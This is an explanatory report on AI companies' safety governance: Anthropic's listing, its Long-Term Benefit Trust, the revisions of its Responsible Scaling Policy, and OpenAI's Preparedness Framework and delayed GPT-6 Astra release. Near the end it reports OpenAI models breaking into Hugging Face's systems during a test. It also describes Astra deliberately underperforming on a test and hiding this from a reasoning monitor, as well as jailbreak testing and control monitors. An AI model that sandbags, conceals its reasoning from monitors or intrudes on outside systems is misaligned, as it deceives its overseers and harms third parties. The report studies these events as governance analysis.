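At the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If they decided that a delay had permanently reduced annual revenue by $1 billion, they might lower their valuation by $22 billion, but they might lower it very little if they thought the same customers would buy a month later.

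The 4% fall came from slow growth, which nobody has linked to Anthropic holding back a model for safety. So the fall is evidence that investors punish disappointing sales, but not that they punish caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that investors were also uneasy about spending across the industry. Media reports had suggested that Anthropic would be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and raise around $100 billion. It was valued at $1.5 trillion and raised less than the suggested amount.

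### Who could order a delay

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. That public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

This allows directors to delay a model at shareholders' expense, but doesn't require them to. The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal stake, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured by a model can bring other claims, but can't use this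 rule to argue that Anthropic should have waited. Directors of an ordinary company can also defend most delays as good for long-term profit, so the special status matters mainly when a delay would clearly leave shareholders worse off.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its purpose. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Through a special class of shares, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Those shares give it no profits and no vote on other matters put to shareholders as a whole.

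The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds another special share. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The public's shares have one vote each, and the shares held mainly by business partners have none.

Suppose testers find a serious fault a week before a launch.

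| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Postpone the launch | The board can overrule or dismiss him |
| Board of directors | Order a delay, or cancel one | The trust can replace most of its members |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace directors who refuse to act | It has power over directors, not over models |
| Co-founders | Elect the other directors and win general votes | They can't vote out the trust's directors on their own |
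| Other shareholders | Sell, complain or sue | They can't outvote the founders |

The trust's power to replace directors is a slow and blunt way to influence a decision that has to be made in a week. The trustees would have to hear about the fault, conclude that the board was wrong, find new directors and wait for them to act, and by then customers might already have the model. The prospect of losing their seats may still influence directors beforehand. The arrangement could also hasten a release, because a board that wanted to launch could overrule a chief executive who wanted to wait.

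This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from a shareholder revolt over a delay, but the company would still have to pay its suppliers and lenders. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs first.

### The critics' case

Critics object that the structure lets a small group decide without requiring it to be cautious. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could restrain a chief executive whose colleagues disagreed with him, but not insiders who all wanted to release a model. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a comparable "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without its consent.

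Such a provision has a sensible purpose, since trustees are unelected and can make mistakes. Many of Anthropic's employees care a great deal about safety and might side with the trustees. But they and the founders own shares, so the people who could overrule the trust have some of the same financial reasons to hurry as outside investors. Mowshowitz adds that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He expects it to run the company once enough founders have left, which would make the choice of trustees much more important.

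Anthropic (2026) calls its safety framework voluntary, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the current version contains no test a model must pass before release. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Most of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed about a slower pace therefore depends on other companies slowing down too, so shareholders need not fear that Anthropic will stop alone.

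Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for treating harm to other people as a possible cost to the company, even though about 30% of it is devoted to risks. In the terms of the inequality, the filing covers s × H, but the public needs to know about H. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else, and complains that its existing reports on its public benefit describe effort instead of results. The omission is unsurprising in a document meant for investors, but it means that a reader can't use the filing to work out whether a delay would be worthwhile for society.

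Anthropic's leaders have sometimes chosen to accept a commercial loss. They refused to let the American government use their models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company warned investors that it could lose other customers as well because of the dispute. The refusal is evidence that the people in control don't always choose revenue. But it concerned how a customer could use a model and didn't delay a release, and it can't show what they would do if a delay cost billions of dollars a month.

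### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI gave a safety committee direct power over releases, which Anthropic's trust lacks. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later set up a business that the charity controlled, with a cap on investors' profits. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

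The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, negotiated conditions before allowing the change. Under Delaware's terms, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

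| | Anthropic | OpenAI after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The trust elects a majority | The foundation appoints all directors |
| Power to stop one model | The trust has none directly | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Shareholders' interests in safety decisions | Directors balance them with other interests | Directors must disregard them |
| Financial stake of the overseeing body | None | About 26% of the company at the restructuring |

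OpenAI's terms are closer to a commitment device, because the company promised them to public officials who can go to court, so it can't drop them simply by publishing a new policy. But the committee's independence is limited. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the restructuring, and the conditions required only two of them to stay off it after a year. The committee's chair was one of the two. The foundation's charitable budget also depends on the value of its OpenAI shares, so a long delay could cost it billions of dollars, while Anthropic's trust would lose nothing.

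OpenAI's history suggests that such powers can be hard to use. In November 2023 the charity's board used its full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of whom stood to profit from an upcoming share sale, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees would risk a similar revolt if they replaced directors to stop a launch that the staff wanted, and since November 2026 they would also have to do so while the company's shares are publicly traded.

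## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

Anthropic promised to accept safety delays to its models three years before it warned investors that such delays were possible. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company, it promised to stop training more powerful models, or to hold back finished ones, whenever its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

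### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on biosafety levels, the American government's standards for handling dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as one that kills thousands of people, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

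Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts failed to get seriously dangerous help from it after dozens of hours of trying on each type of threat.

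Anthropic could not test a model at every moment of its training, so it left a safety margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without any improvement in methods. It planned to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, using tests that would raise an alarm at about a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models become dangerous at 600 units, so the tests raise an alarm from 100. A model that passes at 90 units is next tested at 360, where it triggers the alarm well before reaching 600.

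If a test raised an alarm, Anthropic would stop training unless the next level's containment measures were already in place. It would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would resume training only when the measures were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Deletion would destroy everything the training run had produced, so on paper the company was ready to ignore its sunk costs.

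Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It therefore could not argue that a rival's release had made d, the harm prevented by waiting in the earlier inequality, too small to matter. Anthropic allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Anthropic expected most amendments to be small.

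### Money for a pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training and release. Its business partners would keep the models they already had, so some revenue would continue.

The reserve clause dealt with training costs and investors more directly than any other part of the policy. With enough money in reserve, a developer would not have to borrow on bad terms or default during a pause. But a reserve would not keep customers from leaving for a rival, so a pause could still be expensive.

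IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares the policy with British government guidance, urged other companies to plan for pauses too, and noted that they would need to coordinate to do so. Anthropic's clause did not specify an amount of money or a length of pause, and it gave outsiders no way to check compliance. A stricter version might have required Anthropic to hold enough cash to cover a year of fixed costs, or to have computing contracts that let it postpone payments during a pause.

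The financial promise was gone by March 2025. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and to rehearse how it would carry one out. It probably removed the financial promise in its October 2024 rewrite, since it described the March 2025 changes as minor clarifications. Neither change log mentions the removal. Version 3.0 has no financial promise and no sentence about stakeholders' expectations.

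By September 2026 Anthropic could have paid for a delay of several months with or without the clause. The terms of its long computing contracts would matter much more for a pause of several years. If the financial promise had still applied, Anthropic's negotiators would have had a reason to ask for the right to postpone payments.

### A wider exception, and the first threshold

In the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic also widened its exception for rivals. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's safety framework also has a clause about competitors.

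This was close to the reasoning Anthropic had rejected in 2023. The new exception was in a footnote that a reader could easily miss. In the opening summary of version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models were too weak to help novices build chemical or biological weapons. It had not shown that the models were dangerous either, but under its rules, failing to rule out the danger counted as crossing the threshold. It therefore introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

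Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, thinks the company would not have achieved such strong protection against misuse without something like the original. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains that the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Employees had to run the classifiers cheaply, get business partners to use them too, and deal with customers who were blocked by mistake. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, his account is good evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior when compliance was difficult but feasible.

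Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The only insiders the standard had not covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but now it did not cover any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that misuse by large numbers of customers was far more likely than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the requirement at about the time it had to comply.

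| Version | Promise to pause | Money for a pause | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | Manage finances to support a pause | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Much the same, with temporary safeguards allowed | None, but tell internal stakeholders to expect possible pauses | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
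| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two specified situations | None | No promise to meet the stricter standards alone |

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. The company kept its existing safeguards but dropped its general promise to pause if it could not build stronger ones in time.

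Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability of the model | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
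| Helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Apply similar safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Could sabotage the company that uses it | Report on the risk and on how it monitors its models | Show that its models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research better security, keep full records of AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results | Show that even leading states and its own staff could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |

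Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee this. For models that could speed up research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company promises to report its progress and to try not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to meet them. By April 2026 it had met two goals. One was to launch several ambitious security research projects, which is much easier for a company to control than whether the projects work. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

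Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models. The reports cover unreleased models it uses internally if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model powerful enough to speed up research dramatically and the public version omits important information.

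Anthropic still promises to delay such a powerful model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it were nine months ahead and needed a year of safety work, it could release the model before finishing that work, because its lead would run out first. While the lead lasted, Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting, since customers would have no comparable model to switch to.

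The other situation is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Anthropic would then delay until it had caught up. This promise could be expensive, because competitors could sell their models while Anthropic waited. But it applies only if there is strong evidence about all of them, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it.

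Neither promise applies when two or three developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to release a model early. Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a model while it does so.

Anthropic made several smaller changes later in 2026. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. On 29 April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined the research threshold more fully. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than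 five times their cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did not change its argument against pausing alone.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would fall behind and lose much of its ability to study advanced models and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

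An invented example shows how a pause could increase the danger. Suppose a careful developer has 40% of the market. If everyone used its new model, the risk of a catastrophe would be 1%, and if everyone used its rivals' models, the risk would be 3%. If risk is proportional to use, the total is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3%, or 2.2%. If the careful developer withholds its new model and all its customers switch to the rivals, the risk rises to 3%. If they all stay with its older models, which pose almost no risk, it falls to 1.8%. The pause increases the risk if more than a third of the customers switch.

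In July 2026, Ramp's customers spent twice as much on one of Anthropic's older models as on its newest. If Anthropic's other customers behaved the same way, few would switch during a short pause. Many more would leave during a pause of several years, so the argument against pausing is much stronger for a long pause than a short one. The argument also depends on the developer being safer than its rivals, which any developer can believe about itself. If its new model were as dangerous as theirs, withholding it could never increase the risk in this example.

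Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a similar reason, in comments that Futurism quoted. "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," he said. He added that, with AI advancing so fast, it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, writing in his own name, gives a more detailed defence. The old policy would probably have required Anthropic to protect its most powerful models from theft by foreign governments. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest level of security, the level designed to stop the most capable states.

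Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to act. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite a large trial. Such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. If a company paused during that period, he thinks most people would consider it a false alarm.

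Karnofsky does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, so he would not expect one developer's restraint to spread to others. The race experiment offers some evidence against him, because players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. But they could see every move, and each faced only one rival. A developer that pauses might be copied by one competitor and overtaken by another.

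He also objects to rigid promises in general. They can commit a company to the wrong precautions, and employees may then follow the letter of a rule they think is pointless. They can also distort risk assessments, because if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Removing the required pause should make the reports more candid, but it also means that a report of serious danger need not delay anything. Independent testers with the power to declare a threshold crossed could have addressed the distortion while keeping the pause.

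### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Anthropic encouraged people to read its promise to pause as unilateral. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement to the British government, describes the policy as a set of protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. It contains no warning that the commitment might depend on what rivals did.

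Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text supports only part of this. The board could amend the policy, but the exception based on other developers' actions applied only to an emergency on the scale of a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Less careful commercial rivals would not have qualified until Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024.

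Karnofsky does accept that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was tying itself to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who used the same image for what the company was giving up. Karnofsky says he wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal. He also says that if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy.

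Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises, including what he counts as a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He points out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when the company made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he had never had any faith in the policy and that people should remember he was right to call it empty. A reader who saw the remark on Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

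### GovAI's assessment

The most balanced assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies how to govern AI. They write that their first reaction was rather negative. They think dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and it could have spurred efforts to solve the problem that a company falls behind if it pauses alone. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect.

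They became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its exception for rivals had made the promise conditional in practice. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception later, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and added other measures, which they thought was the best choice.

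Whether openness made up for the loss depends partly on what other companies do. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and Williams and Freund worried that some would weaken their promises without adding reports of their own. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a very capable model. Either would burden the company far less than a pause. They argued that if companies really could not act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

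Their complaint that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" is somewhat weaker now, because since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review, which it could not do when they wrote. But the reviewers still assess Anthropic's account of the risk and have no power to stop a model.

### Dropped before it became expensive

Critics can point to the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful aims to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so this change alone may have saved it little work.

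The more demanding threshold, for a model that dramatically speeds up research, mattered far more. Under version 2.1, reaching it would have required Anthropic to have at least security against theft by states. Karnofsky wrote in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing that threshold or a similarly demanding one within two years. That November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach the research threshold. The steps it must take alone at that point are mostly research, monitoring and reporting.

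Anthropic's later results give an idea of how much revenue a long pause would have cost. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it would have kept rising by that amount every quarter, and a pause would have held it flat, the company would have missed out on $5.4 billion in the first quarter of the pause, $10.8 billion in the second, and about $194 billion in total over two years, even if no existing customers left.

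This looks like the time inconsistency described earlier, in which a promise that was worth making later stops being worth keeping. By 2026 Anthropic had already received much of the benefit of its promise. Other companies had copied its policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on such frameworks. Anthropic lost some trust by breaking the promise, but nine months later investors paid a record sum for its shares. They may not have cared about the promise, or they may have welcomed its withdrawal.

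In the pure form of the problem, however, nothing unforeseen happens between the promise and the decision to break it. Anthropic says two things turned out differently from what it had hoped. Its tests gave ambiguous results, and the American government became more interested in competing than in regulating AI. These are real changes that might lead a sensible company to revise its policy. But competition was no surprise. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some of the highest requirements alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time those requirements applied. Its promise depended on that help, but the text did not state this condition.

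Karnofsky describes the revision mainly as correcting design flaws. He denies that Anthropic acted because its current models had become very dangerous, or because it had only just realised that strong regulation was unlikely. His explanation is compatible with time inconsistency, since people usually notice the flaws in a promise when they have to work out what keeping it would involve.

### What might have made it last

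The original promise put no limit on the cost of a pause, because Anthropic had to wait until its safeguards were ready, even if nobody knew how to build them. A promise to wait up to six months would have been much easier to keep. On the same assumptions as before, it would have cost about $16 billion in lost revenue instead of $194 billion. Six months might not be enough to make a model safe, but it would give outside experts time to examine the model and governments time to respond.

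Anthropic could also have made the promise harder to rewrite. The trust had a right to be consulted about amendments but could not veto them. A veto over any loosening would have given the decision to people who have no financial stake in the company and so would lose no money from a delay. Anthropic could have gone further by writing the promise into contracts with customers, or by making it to public officials who could enforce it in court, as OpenAI did with some of its safety terms in 2025. But it would then have risked being stuck with a rule that had stopped making sense, which is Karnofsky's main worry. A veto carries less of that risk, because the trustees could agree to a change they found reasonable.

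The financial clause would have needed specific figures, such as a fixed sum that Anthropic would keep in reserve and report each year. Anthropic might also have negotiated the right to postpone payments to its suppliers. These measures would have protected it from running out of money during a pause but not from losing customers, so it would also have needed an agreement with its rivals or a law that applied to all of them.

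A notice period would have been simpler. The 2023 policy only required Anthropic to publish an amendment before it took effect. If it had required a year's notice before any loosening, the company could not have waited for a dangerous model to appear and then quickly changed the rules. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year before Anthropic adopted it. With a notice period, customers, employees and lawmakers could have spent that year debating the change while the old promise still applied.

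## OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

Less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of the work on its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, and delayed its release. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra might have reached the highest cyberattack danger level in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. It released Astra on 3 September.

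### High and Critical

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical threshold opens a route with no real precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

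| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| During development | Security controls that meet a listed standard | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
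| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

OpenAI listed the security practices it would require for High models, such as strict limits on staff access and regular outside audits, but it had no such list for Critical models. It had no Critical models in 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened the requirements to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. If reviewers agreed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing severe harm, they could not tell from the framework whether to release it.

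The 2023 version had a firmer limit. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that this version barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. But OpenAI measured risk after adding safeguards, so it could still have released a very capable model if the safeguards lowered its risk score to "medium" or below.

The Safety Advisory Group, which examined GPT-4o's results in 2024, recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

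### The clause about competitors

OpenAI also planned for a rival that was less careful. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of danger. In practice this means lowering them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then meet several conditions:

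- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic used the same reasoning for the exception it added to its policy in 2024, but it did not promise to stay ahead of the careless rival.

OpenAI could weaken its safeguards sharply and still stay ahead of a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI's could fall to 61% and still stop more than the rival's. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has publicly acknowledged the change, and the embarrassment of doing so might deter it from using the clause.

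Rivals can also influence a release even if OpenAI has not met the clause's conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the danger that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. In June, Anthropic had released a version of its most capable hacking model, Mythos, with added safeguards, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its rival had none.

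### What OpenAI paused

The slowdown began with an accident in July, when OpenAI models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI then stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, and decided case by case which work could resume.

In early August, tests showed a large advance in Astra's ability to write software and attack computer systems. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the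 release.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

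OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. Programs inspect a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023, although OpenAI had revised it heavily in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions.

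OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model to customers two days later.

Exactly four weeks passed between the evening of OpenAI's finding and the release. OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is uncertain. It was less than four weeks if the company had planned to launch in late August, and more if the Hugging Face incident had already pushed the launch back. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back delayed those versions rather than this release.

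It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the slowdown. In its September statement, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's computers, which would have given it good reason to tighten security even without a safety framework. The finding about Astra led to stricter rules for that model, which OpenAI described separately.

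### What customers received

OpenAI released Astra to the public but kept its most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, includes a set of tests that asked Astra to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

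Such an arrangement lowers the cost of caution because a developer can restrict a dangerous ability and still sell the model for other work, instead of withholding the whole model and losing all the revenue it would have earned. But the restrictions have to work, because every customer is using a model that has the ability.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. In a test focused on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of these prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Separate programs screened requests and answers, and OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

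Other safeguards were meant to stop Astra from causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated it from the internet during risky work, and required it to pass behaviour tests before staff could use it. The company also extended its internal monitoring to customers. The monitor can pause a task if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions, but OpenAI warned that the pause might interrupt legitimate work or come too late to prevent harm.

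One of these protections, monitoring the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over what it revealed in that reasoning. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra concealing its abilities in this way.

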